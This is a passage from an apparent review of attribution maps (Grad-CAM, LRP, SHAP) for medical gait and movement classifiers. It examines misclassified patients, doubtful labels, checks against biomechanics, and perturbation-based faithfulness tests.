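If the maps explain the predicted class, a detected patient's map breaks down the disease score and a missed patient's map breaks down the healthy score, which makes them hard to compare. Explaining the true class solves this for patients, but healthy people's maps then break down the healthy score, so they are hard to compare with the patients' maps. Clinicians also can't use this option, because they don't yet know the true class. Explaining the disease class for everyone makes the maps comparable across true positives,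 false negatives, true negatives and false positives. *Classification of cystoid macular edema status from retinal vasculitis fluorescein angiography images*, a study of swelling in the retina, does this. Even a true-negative map can then contain warm colours, which mark regions that raised the disease score, but not enough to cross the threshold.

The choice between the disease map and the healthy map matters for the many networks that have a separate score for each class. CAM and Grad-CAM use separate weights for each score, as the formulas in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (2025) show. Grad-CAM then usually sets negative values to zero, as does the version used in *A Novel CustNetGC Boosted Model with Spectral Features for Parkinson's Disease Prediction* (2025). The choice hardly matters for a network with a single score, positive for disease and negative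 for health, as long as the method keeps both signs, because the healthy map is then the disease map with the colours swapped.

Suppose that, before negative values are set to zero, the late swing of the leg has a value of 3 in the Parkinson's map and 2 in the healthy map, while heel contact has −1 and 1. The prediction depends on the difference between the two scores, so late swing favours "Parkinson's" by 1 and heel contact favours "healthy" by 2. After negative values are set to zero, the Parkinson's map shows 3 for late swing and 0 for heel contact, and the healthy map shows 2 and 1. Late swing is then the brightest part of both maps, although it favours "Parkinson's" overall. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the difference between the two scores with a method that keeps both positive and negative values.

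Real maps show a similar overlap. In *Sway frequencies may predict postural instability in Parkinson's disease*, Engel, Greulich and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people standing still on a games-console balance board in front of a motion sensor. Their networks classified images showing the strength of each body sway frequency over time. The Grad-CAM maps for "Parkinson's" highlighted frequencies above 1 Hz. The maps for "healthy" were more varied but also highlighted the higher frequencies. Fast sway therefore affects the networks' output, but the maps don't show whether more of it raises or lowers the Parkinson's score.

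Engel and colleagues averaged their maps by predicted class, so the "Parkinson's" average includes any healthy people whom the network misclassified. With data on the sideways movement of the body's centre of mass, all 250 networks classified every validation image correctly, so the "Parkinson's" average included no healthy people and there were no errors to study. With data on the forward and backward movement of the centre of pressure under the feet, sensitivity averaged 85% and specificity 89%. If the network chosen for the maps performed like the average one, roughly one in nine images used for the "Parkinson's" map came from a healthy person.

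A classifier with more than two classes offers more maps to choose from. *3D Digital Twin Visualization of Multiclass GRF-Based Gait Disorder Classification* (Son and Shin, 2026) computes positive and negative relevance separately for healthy gait and for several groups of musculoskeletal impairment. If a classifier of this kind misclassified a knee patient as an ankle patient, the "ankle" map would show what supported "ankle", but some of the same evidence might support "knee" just as strongly. A map of the difference between the two scores would show why "ankle" scored higher.

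### Which patients the reader sees

Researchers who show only one or two patients tend to choose clear cases. Groos and colleagues plot risk window by window for two infants, both of whom their system classified correctly and confidently, although it misclassified 13 of the 139 test infants. Passmore and colleagues illustrate their saliency maps with one infant, who had normal movements and was correctly classified.

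Kwon, Clifford and colleagues (2023), in *An Explainable Spatial-Temporal Graphical Convolutional Network to Score Freezing of Gait*, trained a network on motion capture from 57 patients to score the severity of freezing from 0 to 4. They picked four-second windows with highly confident predictions and showed which part of each window the network had used. The highlighted movements matched the signs that specialists learn to look for. Such a match is least surprising for confident predictions, which often concern textbook cases. The network's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 17% lower in patients aged 69 or over, so maps of the errors in that group would be more informative.

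Wrong predictions can also be confident. In *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, a model gave a Parkinson's patient a 0.734 probability of having amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

Krasteva and colleagues chose more useful examples, which compare correctly and wrongly classified strides from the same person. The model classified one of a healthy person's strides correctly, assigned another to Huntington's disease and assigned a third to Parkinson's. The person's age, height and weight are the same in all three, so they can't explain why the predictions differ. The examples show the model's input rather than attribution maps, since the paper's "Occupancy Heatmap" is a way of turning force signals into an image. Attribution maps for such strides would rule out many explanations that a comparison between different people leaves open.

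Averages don't depend on the choice of a single patient, but they can hide errors. *GaitScreen* averages absolute SHAP values over all the test trials, so a force counts equally whether it raised the "pathological" score or lowered it by the same amount. In the infant videos, Passmore and colleagues found that the average maps for normal and abnormal predictions were alike, with the highest saliency in the lower body. Only 28% of the abnormal predictions were right, so most of the maps in the "abnormal" average come from false alarms. Their saliency also measures how strongly the output would react to a change in the input, not in which direction, so similar maps can accompany opposite predictions.

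Average attribution scores can influence the design of the next model. *Multimodal Fusion of Skeleton Dynamics and Clinical Gait Features* (2026) describes a network that grades the severity of cerebral palsy. Its Grad-CAM scores were between 0.68 and 0.96 for points on the head and 0.02 for the ankles. The researchers used these scores to decide which body regions to measure in more detail. If the scores partly reflect wrong predictions, whatever caused those errors also influenced that decision.

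### When the label is in doubt

Even a later diagnosis by a doctor can be wrong. In Groos and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the 557 children were 23 months old or younger when doctors last assessed whether they had cerebral palsy. The researchers acknowledge that early assessment may have missed several mild cases, so some of the seven false positives could be children with mild cerebral palsy.

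Ravichandran and colleagues describe pseudo-labels for gait samples, made by automatically sorting the samples into two clusters. A prediction that disagrees with such a label may still be right about the patient.

Even with reliable labels, missed patients can differ from detected ones in ways that have little to do with the model. The system of Groos and colleagues detected all eight infants with cerebral palsy who later couldn't walk, but only seven of the twelve who could. It detected 12 of 13 infants with spastic cerebral palsy on both sides of the body, but only three of seven with the one-sided form. Comparing the maps of missed and detected infants would therefore largely mean comparing mild, one-sided cerebral palsy with the severe, two-sided form.

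### Freezing of gait: a stooped patient and two doubtful labels

Filtjens and colleagues studied 14 people with Parkinson's disease who had reported freezing of gait in the previous month. The participants stopped their medication overnight, then walked straight ahead or turned through 180 or 360 degrees, sometimes while doing a mental task. Ten froze during the test period, but only seven did so in view of the cameras. Those seven had 56 episodes in total, with one patient having 18 and another only one.

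The researchers trained the network to distinguish the last complete stride before each freezing episode from "functional" strides, which did not lead to freezing. The functional strides came from the patients who froze on camera and from the seven who did not. Where possible, the researchers matched each pre-freezing stride with a functional one from the same patient, in the same part of the same turn, so that the network couldn't simply learn to recognise turning. They tested each patient's strides with a network trained on the other 13 patients.

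Accuracy averaged 86.8% per patient, compared with 85.9% for a linear support vector machine, a much simpler model that adds up weighted inputs. The difference amounts to about three strides and is not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The errors, worked out from the accuracy for each patient, were very unevenly spread:

| Patient | Strides | Network's errors | Linear model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
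| 1 | 33 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 22 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 (froze off camera) | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 (froze off camera) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| The other eight | 76 | 0 | 3 |

The network missed ten pre-freezing strides and raised twelve false alarms. It classified all ten of patient five's strides as functional, but five of them were pre-freezing, which accounts for half of the misses. Filtjens and colleagues left this patient out of the average map of the patients who froze on camera and drew a separate map for them.

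The average map of the other six patients had positive relevance (red, for freezing) where the knee stayed straight while the foot was on the ground, and where the knee bent less than usual and the ankle stayed fixed as the leg swung forward. Negative relevance (blue, for functional gait) appeared at the greatest hip extension and knee bend. The average used three pre-freezing and three functional strides from each patient, except the one who froze only once. The caption includes no rule for excluding misclassified strides, so the average may contain some, for example from patient two, who had the most errors.

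Patient five's map had almost no red. The joint-angle curves showed a severe stoop, with the hips and knees strongly bent, and in the map this bending counted as evidence of functional gait in both kinds of stride. Filtjens and colleagues conclude that the network misclassified the pre-freezing strides because it relied on the patient's unusual posture. This explanation is sensible, because if the typical warning sign is a leg that hardly bends, the network may fail to detect it in a patient whose legs are always strongly bent.

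But the map supports this explanation less than it seems to. The lack of red largely follows from the prediction, since the network classified all ten strides as functional. The position of the blue doesn't distinguish this patient either, because the strongest evidence for functional gait was also at the peak bend of the hip and knee in healthy people and in patients who don't freeze. Patient five stands out because of the shape of the curves, which the researchers could have seen without the colours.

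The stoop didn't hide every sign of the coming freeze. Using the same joint angles, the linear model classified seven of patient five's ten strides correctly, so at least two of the five pre-freezing strides must have been among them.

Seven of the twelve false alarms came from patients 13 and 14. Both had frozen during the test period, but out of the cameras' view, so all of their strides in the dataset were labelled "functional". Filtjens and colleagues acknowledge that functional strides included severely impaired movement, and that some might have led to freezing if the test had continued. They also mention a theory that gait deteriorates gradually until it crosses a threshold and freezing begins. If so, some of these false alarms may have been justified warnings.

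The linear model made the same number of errors as the network on these two patients. This could be because their strides resembled pre-freezing strides, but two models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. Patient 12 also froze off camera, but the network raised no false alarms for that patient.

Filtjens and colleagues show no maps for patients 13 and 14. If maps of the false alarms showed red on a straight knee and a fixed ankle, that would be a good reason to look at the video again and check the labels.

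The researchers also tested the network on people who don't freeze. It raised a false alarm for 26 of 2,421 strides from patients with Parkinson's disease and for one of 2,258 strides from healthy people. The maps for these groups average all the strides and contain almost no red. With so few false alarms, the averages would look like this whatever the maps for the misclassified strides showed.

### Multiple sclerosis: errors that look like the predicted class

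Creagh, Lipsmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis*, looked at errors in a larger group of 97 participants: 24 healthy people, 52 with mild multiple sclerosis (MS) and 21 with moderate MS. The researchers asked them to walk outside the clinic for two minutes every day for 24 weeks, with a smartphone in a running belt. The network classified 2.56-second windows of accelerometer recordings. A majority vote over the windows decided the class of each walk, and a vote over the walks decided the class of each person. The best networks distinguished healthy people from those with moderate MS with 91% accuracy, and from those with mild MS with 78% accuracy.

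In a typical healthy walk, relevance fell on the sharp changes in acceleration at each step. In a typical walk from a person with moderate MS, it fell on the steps and on the rapid disturbances that came with them. The misclassified walks resembled the class the network predicted. When the network classified people with MS as healthy, their recordings had clear steps, where relevance fell. When it wrongly predicted moderate MS, the steps were less distinct, and relevance fell on rapid disturbances.

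Part of this resemblance comes from the method. In the convolutional layers, Creagh and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes relevance only to contributions that support the output. They coloured evidence for MS red and evidence for "healthy" blue. If every layer followed this rule, the whole map would be the colour of the predicted class, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The last layers use the epsilon rule, which allows some mixing of the two colours.

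Creagh and colleagues suggest using α = 2 and β = 1 in future, to also show evidence against the predicted class. This would be particularly useful for errors, because the map of a missed patient might then show signs of MS that were too weak to change the prediction.

The recordings also resembled the predicted class, which may be due more to the labels than to the network. The labels describe a person's disease, but the network classifies a few seconds of walking. People with mild MS took an average of 5.3 seconds to walk 25 feet, barely longer than the healthy participants' 5.0 seconds. Many of them may have walked normally most of the time, in which case "healthy" was a fair description of the recording.

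People with mild and moderate MS can also have similar levels of disability. Creagh and colleagues separated the two groups at 3.5 on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, on which clinicians rate disability from 0 to 10. The two people whose walks illustrate mild and moderate MS had average ratings of 3.25 and 3.8.

To show a typical walk for each group, the researchers randomly drew 2,000 windows that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. An algorithm aligned these windows in time and merged them into one artificial window, and the researchers computed a map for it. The network assigned the three artificial windows to the right groups with probabilities of about 0.9, which is unsurprising because each was an average of confident, correct cases.

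The resulting maps show typical examples of windows that the network classified correctly and confidently, so they don't represent all patients. They leave out the errors, but the same procedure could use confidently misclassified windows to produce maps of a typical false alarm and a typical missed patient.

### Maps for all four outcomes

Maps that cover all four outcomes appear to be very rare in research on gait and infant movement, including work published in 2025 and 2026, though tremor research may include exceptions. Creagh and colleagues come close by describing errors in both directions and showing examples in a supplement. An exact count is hard to give because the review by Xiang and colleagues lists the explanation method, data type and relevance measure for each of its 31 gait studies, but not whether the maps separate right from wrong predictions. The review also excluded 32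 studies because their models performed poorly, and those studies probably had the most errors to examine.

Researchers in medical imaging have published more comparisons of this kind. The retinal study shows one map for each outcome, but the researchers chose the examples after seeing the results. They also used the eye with the stronger evidence of disease for each patient. *AI calls the bluff*, a breast cancer study, shows heatmaps for cancers that the network detected, three that it missed and three benign cases that it mistook for cancer.

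In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, the attribution map for a false positive highlights the back of the knee. The researchers think the network misclassified a normal blood vessel there as an abnormal artery. A radiologist can check whether the highlighted spot contains a vessel. It is harder to tell what led to a misclassification from a highlighted stretch of a knee-angle curve, because the stretch contains no object to recognise.

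### What a comparison can show about an error

A misclassified patient's map will probably resemble the maps of the predicted class. An attribution method computes the map from the recording and the network, and uses the diagnosis at most to choose which class to explain. If an ill person and a healthy person had identical recordings, their maps for the same class would also be identical, even though one of the two predictions would be wrong.

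Suppose the earlier three-input model, f = 2a − b + 0.5c, flags Parkinson's disease when the score exceeds 1. The patient with a trunk lean (a) of 0.6, a push-off (b) of 0.4 and a step unevenness (c) of 0.8 scores 1.2. A healthy person with a sore back and values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 also scores 1.2. The contributions are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.4 for the patient and 1.4, −0.4 and 0.2 for the healthy person. The two maps look much alike, and both are faithful. The second map correctly attributes the false alarm mainly to the lean, but it does not show that a sore back caused the lean.

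Comparing people with the same prediction but different diagnoses is more informative. Researchers could compare false positives with true positives that have similar scores, and false negatives with true negatives. If the false positives consistently had more relevance on trunk lean than the true positives, that would suggest the model misclassifies leaning from other causes as Parkinson's disease.

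Such a comparison needs many errors from many people, but the 22 errors in the freezing study came from only six patients. With 303 values per map, testing each value separately at the 5% level would also produce about 15 false differences by chance, on average. Neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together, so these differences could easily form a continuous stretch that looks like a meaningful phase of the stride. A pattern across many patients may also not help with one patient. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether they can spot an error from a single map.

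A difference between maps can suggest why an error happened, but testing that explanation requires changing the network's input. For patient five, the researchers could reduce the constant bend in the hip and knee curves while leaving the size and timing of the movements unchanged. If the network then recognised the pre-freezing strides and still classified the functional ones correctly, the stoop would be a likely cause of the misses. They could also add the same bend to other patients' pre-freezing strides and check whether the network then missed them. Both tests would be imperfect because a real stoop also changes how a person moves, so the network might react to the unnatural combination of posture and movement.

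Another test would be to retrain the network with more stooped patients and see whether it still misses patient five's pre-freezing strides. Adding the same number of upright patients instead would show whether any improvement came from the posture or just from more data. Patients who both freeze and stoop severely may be hard to find at a single hospital. Multicentre projects could help, such as the one in Yang, Carlon and colleagues' *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* (2026), though it uses wearable sensors instead of joint angles from motion capture.

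In the smartphone study, the network misclassified a healthy person's walk as moderate MS. Researchers could filter the rapid disturbances out of that recording and run the network again. If the prediction changed to "healthy", the disturbances probably caused the error. The test wouldn't show where the disturbances came from, however. A loose running belt might shake much like an unsteady leg, and researchers would have to watch the person walk to tell which it was.

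## Average maps checked against biomechanics and expert judgement

Gait researchers often check attribution maps by averaging them across many people and asking whether the highlighted parts match what is known about movement. Few test a map by changing the recording and running the network again.

### What makes one walker recognisable

Horst and colleagues used models to tell healthy people apart, so their maps were meant to show what was distinctive about each person's gait, not signs of disease. Each participant walked barefoot over force plates 20 times in one session. One stood out for how the ankle extended late in each step, and another for a sideways force shortly after the foot landed. Of the six people whose joint-angle maps the paper shows together, only one stood out mainly for the forward swing of the leg.

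No textbook describes what is distinctive about a particular healthy person, so Horst and colleagues had no external standard for these maps and checked their consistency instead. In most cases, different types of model relied on similar features for the same person. The convolutional networks' maps also changed little from one walk to the next, with a spread of about 0.3 times the average relevance for the force data. For a simple linear network the spread was 4.3 times the average, although that network still identified 95.4% of the walks correctly. In a linear model, LRP multiplies each input by its weight, so the scatter probably came from the network and not from the attribution method. Consistent maps suggest that a model is steady, but they don't show that the maps are right, because an unfaithful method can produce the same wrong map every time.

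Horst and colleagues suggest that an unusual feature in someone's map could be an early sign of a complaint, and that therapists might respond with insoles or muscle training. Their data can't support this, because none of the participants had a gait disorder and the researchers did not follow them to see who developed one.

The results point to a risk for disease classifiers, which may learn to recognize individual patients instead of the disease. Each patient in a training set has a diagnosis, so anything that identifies the patient also predicts the diagnosis. Suppose one of fourteen people with Parkinson's disease has always landed hard on the left heel. The network can classify that patient's strides correctly by learning to associate a hard left heel strike with Parkinson's. It may then wrongly classify someone new who is healthy but has the same habit as having the disease.

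Horst and colleagues split each person's 20 walks across training, validation and test data, which suits the task of recognising people who are in the training data. Duncanson, Horst and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, showed that networks can also recognise new people by their gait. Using force data from 740 healthy people in four countries, they trained networks on some people and then used the networks to match recordings of others. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%, depending on which datasets they combined. Networks trained on people who wore their own shoes and walked at several speeds recognised new people with 89% to 99% accuracy. Footwear, walking speed and body mass all helped to make a gait recognisable.

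Splitting data by patient stops a network from getting a high test score by recognising people, but the network can still learn individual patients' habits during training. This is most likely when the training set has few patients.

### Testing for a difference at every moment of the step

With a disease classifier, researchers can measure where patients and healthy people differ without using the classifier. Slijepcevic and colleagues did this for 132 patients (37 with hip, 52 with knee and 43 with ankle disorders) and 62 healthy controls. They trained a support vector machine, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept all of each person's recordings on the same side of each split. They averaged the maps by true class, so the results don't show how maps differ between correctly classified and misclassified patients.

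For the statistical side they used statistical parametric mapping (SPM), a test for group differences at each moment of a movement. At moment τ of the step, it computes

t(τ) = (m₁(τ) − m₂(τ)) / SE(τ)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average forces at that moment, and SE is the standard error of their difference. Repeating the calculation along the force curve gives a curve of t values. Testing all 606 force values separately would produce many false differences by chance, so SPM sets one threshold for the whole t curve. Forces change smoothly, so neighbouring values are not independent, and the threshold takes this into account. If the groups did not differ, a t curve from equally smooth data would cross the threshold somewhere only 5% of the time. A stretch of the step where t is above the threshold counts as a significant difference.

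A large sample can make a tiny difference statistically significant, so Slijepcevic and colleagues compared relevance with effect size, which measures the difference between groups relative to the variation within them. The correlation was 0.73 with rescaled forces and 0.61 without rescaling, so relevance tended to be high where the groups differed most. But a straight-line fit to effect size accounts for only 53% of the variation in relevance with rescaling and 37% without it.

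The remaining disagreement is worth a closer look, because a mismatch can mean several things:

| | Groups differ clearly | Groups hardly differ |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance | The model may use the difference | The input may correct for another input, the model may have fitted noise, or the map may be wrong |
| Low relevance | Another input may carry the same information, or the map may have a blind spot | Neither method gives a reason to think the input matters |

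Patients and healthy people differed clearly in the horizontal forces, but without rescaling, the maps gave these forces almost no relevance. The maps may still be accurate. The vertical force could largely replace the horizontal ones, so the classifiers may have ignored the difference.

Relevance also didn't match statistical difference at the start and end of the step, where two of the three types of classifier had their highest relevance after rescaling. One possible explanation is that a model can need an input that doesn't differ between the groups. Suppose one trunk sensor measures a patient's lean plus the slope of the corridor, and a second sensor measures only the slope. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. Patients and controls walk on the same slopes, so SPM finds no difference in the second reading, but a faithful map still gives it considerable relevance.

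Data processing could also be responsible. In *GaitRec, a large-scale ground reaction force dataset of healthy and impaired gait*, Horsak, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2020) describe a larger dataset from the same research group. They warn that its processed curves vary slightly at the first and last points, which might affect machine learning. They cut off all forces below 25 newtons and then divided the curves by body weight. That threshold is 3.4% of body weight for a 74-kilogram person (the healthy group's average) but 2.9% for an 87-kilogram person (the ankle patients' average). If the earlier study prepared its curves in a similar way, the ends of those curves could indicate a person's weight.

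Slijepcevic and colleagues, who also had two clinical experts assess the maps, conclude that the explanations match clinically relevant features of gait, but caution that walking speed and body mass may have had an effect. The groups also differed by sex. Men made up 104 of the 132 patients and 28 of the 62 controls, according to the participant data in Xiang and colleagues' review.

### One fidelity check in 31 studies

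Most gait studies do not combine a statistical test with expert review. Xiang and colleagues searched four databases for journal articles published between 2000 and October 2024, screened 3,676 records and included 31 studies. Sixteen used model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs. Twelve used methods designed for a particular kind of model, and three used hybrids, such as a network with built-in attention weights combined with a graph of the joints.

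SHAP was the most common method, used in 11 studies. Seven studies used LRP, and four used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) or a variant. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a recording, computes the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

The studies covered Parkinson's disease, stroke, cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, loss of muscle mass in old age, and various joint and foot problems. At least six included only healthy people, including the one by Horst and colleagues. Sample sizes ranged from 20 to 10,431 people, and ten of the 31 studies had fewer than 50 participants. In samples that small, one person's way of moving can considerably influence an average map.

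Xiang and colleagues found that only one study assessed the fidelity of its local explanations, which explain individual predictions. They define fidelity as how accurately an explanation represents the model's decision logic, which is close to what faithfulness means for a map. The one study that did so used a variant of LIME on recordings from people with musculoskeletal impairments. For methods like LIME, fidelity usually means how closely the simple model they fit reproduces the original model's outputs for similar recordings. This is useful to check, but models with similar outputs can still weigh correlated inputs differently.

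The field may have done slightly better than this count suggests. *Explainable AI and Machine Learning Towards Human Gait Deterioration Analysis* (2023) removed the most relevant inputs step by step and compared the effect on predictions with the effect of removing random inputs. Still, most of the gait literature relies on plausibility. The review summarises many findings in these terms, for example that the highlighted features fit known signs of a disorder or that relevance agrees with a clinical severity scale.

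The review's quality scores don't reflect this gap. Xiang and colleagues rated the studies on 12 criteria, and every study scored between 83% and 92%. Most of the criteria concern general matters such as participant selection, statistics and presentation of results, so a study can score well without evidence that its maps are faithful. Xiang and colleagues do recommend that developers report fidelity or consistency alongside accuracy.

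### Plausible maps as a reason for trust

Some recent papers go further and present plausible maps as a reason to trust a model. Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Gait Abnormality Detection Using Dual-Dataset CNN-LSTM Models*, report 98.6% accuracy in separating normal from abnormal walking. They overlay Grad-CAM heatmaps on walking silhouettes and say the network focuses on "clinically meaningful regions" such as leg swing and posture. They argue that such explanations support trust and make clinical adoption more likely.

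The silhouettes, however, come from OU-MVLP, a database of more than 10,000 people that has no medical labels. According to the paper's description of the architecture, the network's task was to identify people. If so, the heatmaps would show what makes people recognisable, as in the study by Horst and colleagues, not what makes a gait abnormal. Elsewhere the paper describes the task as a choice between two classes, but the database contains only normal walking. In either case, a clinician cannot learn from a highlighted leg how the system detects disease.

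The 98.6% refers to a different dataset, GAVD, which consists of video clips of normal and abnormal gait. Agarwal and colleagues say they split it by subject, and they list 1,800 subjects. The dataset has 1,791 clips, so they seem to have counted each clip as a person. *Computer Vision for Clinical Gait Analysis* (2024), which introduced GAVD, took the clips from just over 450 online videos, or about four clips per video. Clips of the same person in the same clothes and room could therefore have ended up in both training and test data.

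Agarwal and colleagues also report that adding Grad-CAM and SHAP raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.3%, and suggest that these tools helped the network learn better features. But they describe both as post-hoc, and explaining a trained network does not change its predictions. Unless they used the maps in training, the improvement must have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs.

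Son and Shin are more cautious, offering their LRP maps as a way to make the model more transparent and saying that the maps show the evidence the model used, not clinical causes. They averaged the maps for each type of injury and found that relevance fell on limited parts of the step, which they relate to loading, braking and propulsion. They did not compare the maps with a statistical test or ask clinicians to review them.

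The network adds its signals from the left and right foot, and Son and Shin divided the relevance equally between the two at that point. Even if the network had relied almost entirely on one foot, the other would still have received half of the relevance. The maps are therefore a poor guide to which foot mattered more, though they can suggest when in each foot's step the evidence lay.

Son and Shin split the GaitRec data by recording session to prevent leakage, but this still allows the same patient to appear in both the training and test sets. Horsak and colleagues report that the rehabilitation centre usually measured patients once a week during their stay. Patients had about 33 walks each, usually ten per session, so they averaged roughly three sessions. Since 94% of the walks were in the training set, a test patient with several sessions had almost certainly contributed to the training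 data too. Accuracy was 99.0% on the validation data and 90.1% on the test data, a gap that Son and Shin do not explain.

*GaitScreen* used the same dataset, kept only one session per person and put each person entirely in training, validation or test data. It distinguished healthy from impaired gait with 87.7% accuracy. Son and Shin's model reached a higher figure on what seems a harder task, distinguishing healthy gait from ten types of injury. This could be because the same patients appeared in both its training and test data, but the two models also used different inputs and different mixes of patients. *GaitScreen*'s SHAP values cover only one of the three components whose outputs the system averages, and the paper says they don't explain the final score.

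### From a plausible average to one patient

Agreement with biomechanics is some evidence in a model's favour. If relevance falls where patients and healthy people walk differently, the model is more likely to be using those differences, provided that the map is faithful. If relevance fell mainly where the two groups walk alike, a developer would have good reason to look for noise or a processing fault.

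Agreement with SPM can't show that the map is faithful to the classifier, because SPM analyses only the recordings. A program that ignored the classifier and coloured the force curve by effect size would agree with SPM perfectly. Suppose also that patients lean further forward than healthy people and take less even steps. One network might use only the lean and another only the step times. A map that highlighted both features would fit the biomechanics but be wrong about both networks.

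Some of the agreement may come from the arithmetic of the attribution method. The basic LRP rule multiplies inputs by weights, so large forces tend to receive more relevance. If the groups also differ most where the forces are large, the map and the statistics will partly agree whatever the network has learned.

Expert judgement has a similar weakness, because clinicians can connect almost any part of a stride with some disorder. They can read a bright patch at heel contact as a cautious landing, one in mid-step as poor balance, and one at push-off as a weak calf. In a stricter test, experts would rate real maps mixed with decoys, such as maps from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, without knowing which were which. If the decoys scored as well as the real maps, the experts' approval would be little evidence about the classifier. Even when a map correctly shows that the classifier relies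 on a region clinicians expect, the classifier may be using a shortcut, since walking slowly lowers some of the same force peaks as a painful leg does.

Averages also hide differences between patients. If relevance falls entirely on the knee for half of a group and entirely on the hip for the other half, the average map shows both joints equally. This average doesn't match any individual patient's map, even though it may look like a sensible description of the disorder.

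A significant difference between groups also doesn't make a region a reliable guide to one person's diagnosis. If the average forces of 132 patients and 62 controls differed by half a standard deviation at some moment of the step, the t value would be about 3.2, which a single test would produce by chance only about once in 700 times. But a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify only 60% of people correctly, assuming the forces in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

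## Perturbation tests of whether the maps reflect the model

A developer can test an attribution map by changing the recording. If the map ranks the right knee highest, altering the right knee's movement should change the model's score more than altering a random joint. Few gait studies have tried this, so most of the evidence comes from related work on recognising everyday actions and predicting cerebral palsy from infant videos. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review, reports that even in activity recognition, researchers still commonly judge explanations by eye and have no standard test protocol.

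### Faithfulness as a change in the score

The usual measures of faithfulness are two prediction gaps:

PGI(k) = average of |f(X) − f(X′)|, where X′ is the recording X with its k highest-ranked inputs altered

PGU(k) = average of |f(X) − f(X′)|, where X′ is X with all the other inputs altered

PGI is the prediction gap on important features and PGU is the gap on unimportant ones, each averaged over many altered copies. A faithful map should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Nobody knows in advance how high PGI should be, so researchers also compute both for a random ranking. They usually repeat the test for every k and report the area under the resulting curve.

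The earlier three-input model, f = 2a − b + 0.5c, shows how this works. For the same patient (a = 0.6, b = 0.4, c = 0.8), trunk lean (a) ranks first when the baseline is zero, but step unevenness (c) ranks first when the baseline is an average healthy walker. The table shows tests of both rankings with k = 1, first moving inputs up or down by 0.1 at random, then replacing them with the healthy average.

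| Ranking | PGI, shift of 0.1 | PGU, shift of 0.1 | PGI, healthy values | PGU, healthy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean first | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Unevenness first | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The ranking that puts unevenness first does worse than random when the inputs are shifted by 0.1, but best of all when they are replaced with healthy values. This ranking comes from an exact attribution of a model with no hidden parts. Shifting the inputs slightly measures how steeply the score responds to each one, while replacing them with healthy values measures what separates this patient from a healthy walker. A map can therefore fail a test because the two measure different things.

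*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several other measures of faithfulness and warns that they are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the highest-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those inputs. Another tests whether the contributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline's, which methods designed to meet this condition pass automatically.

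### Stability

Stability is how little the map changes when the recording changes slightly. The relative input stability (RIS) of a map e is

RIS = max over X′ of ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / ‖(X − X′) / X‖

where e′ is the map for the altered recording X′, and the double bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers. Only altered recordings with the same prediction count, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. If a joint's coordinate moves by 1% and its relevance changes by 10%, the ratio is 10. Lower is better. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the relative change in the model's output instead, and relative representation stability (RRS) by the change in the scores before the softmax.

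A map can be consistent and still wrong. A map can also easily be more stable than a random one, because a random map is redrawn each time and is therefore about as unstable as a map can be.

### Movements that no body makes

Removing a joint from a recording is difficult because the network still requires coordinates for it. If recordings are centred on the pelvis, setting the knee's coordinates to zero puts the knee inside the pelvis. As with all-zero baselines, the score may then change only because the resulting pose is anatomically impossible.

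Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024), in *From Movements to Metrics*, object to masking for this reason. They instead move each chosen joint a fixed distance in a random direction and keep the same offset in every frame, so the joint's path shifts but keeps its shape. They started with 2.5 cm, which is within the 1 to 7 cm error of the depth camera that made the recordings. Shifting a knee can still lengthen the thigh and shorten the shin, but only slightly.

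A shift large enough to change the prediction may no longer be realistic. Developers can avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs by retraining it without the top-ranked joints, but the retrained network is a different model and may rely on other joints.

### Worse than random at recognising actions

Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen tested CAM and Grad-CAM on a network that recognises 60 everyday actions from moving stick figures. The network was 92.1% accurate on people outside the training data. They picked its easiest action, jumping up, which it recognised in 275 of 276 recordings, and its hardest, writing, which it recognised in 174 of 272. They then repeated the tests with shifts of up to 80 cm, far more than they recommend, to see how the metrics would behave.

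CAM and Grad-CAM ranked the joints identically, which is no coincidence. When a network ends in an average followed by a weighted sum, the gradients that Grad-CAM uses are the CAM weights divided by a constant. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation. The areas for CAM and for the random ranking were as follows:

| Action and shift | PGI, CAM | PGI, random | PGU, CAM | PGU, random |
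|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, 2.5 cm | 2.08 | 2.19 | 1.51 | 1.83 |
| Writing, 40 cm | 10.86 | 12.23 | 7.83 | 9.16 |
| Writing, 80 cm | 15.06 | 14.99 | 10.79 | 13.25 |
| Jumping up, 2.5 cm | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Jumping up, 80 cm | 2.28 | 5.47 | 0.94 | 1.15 |

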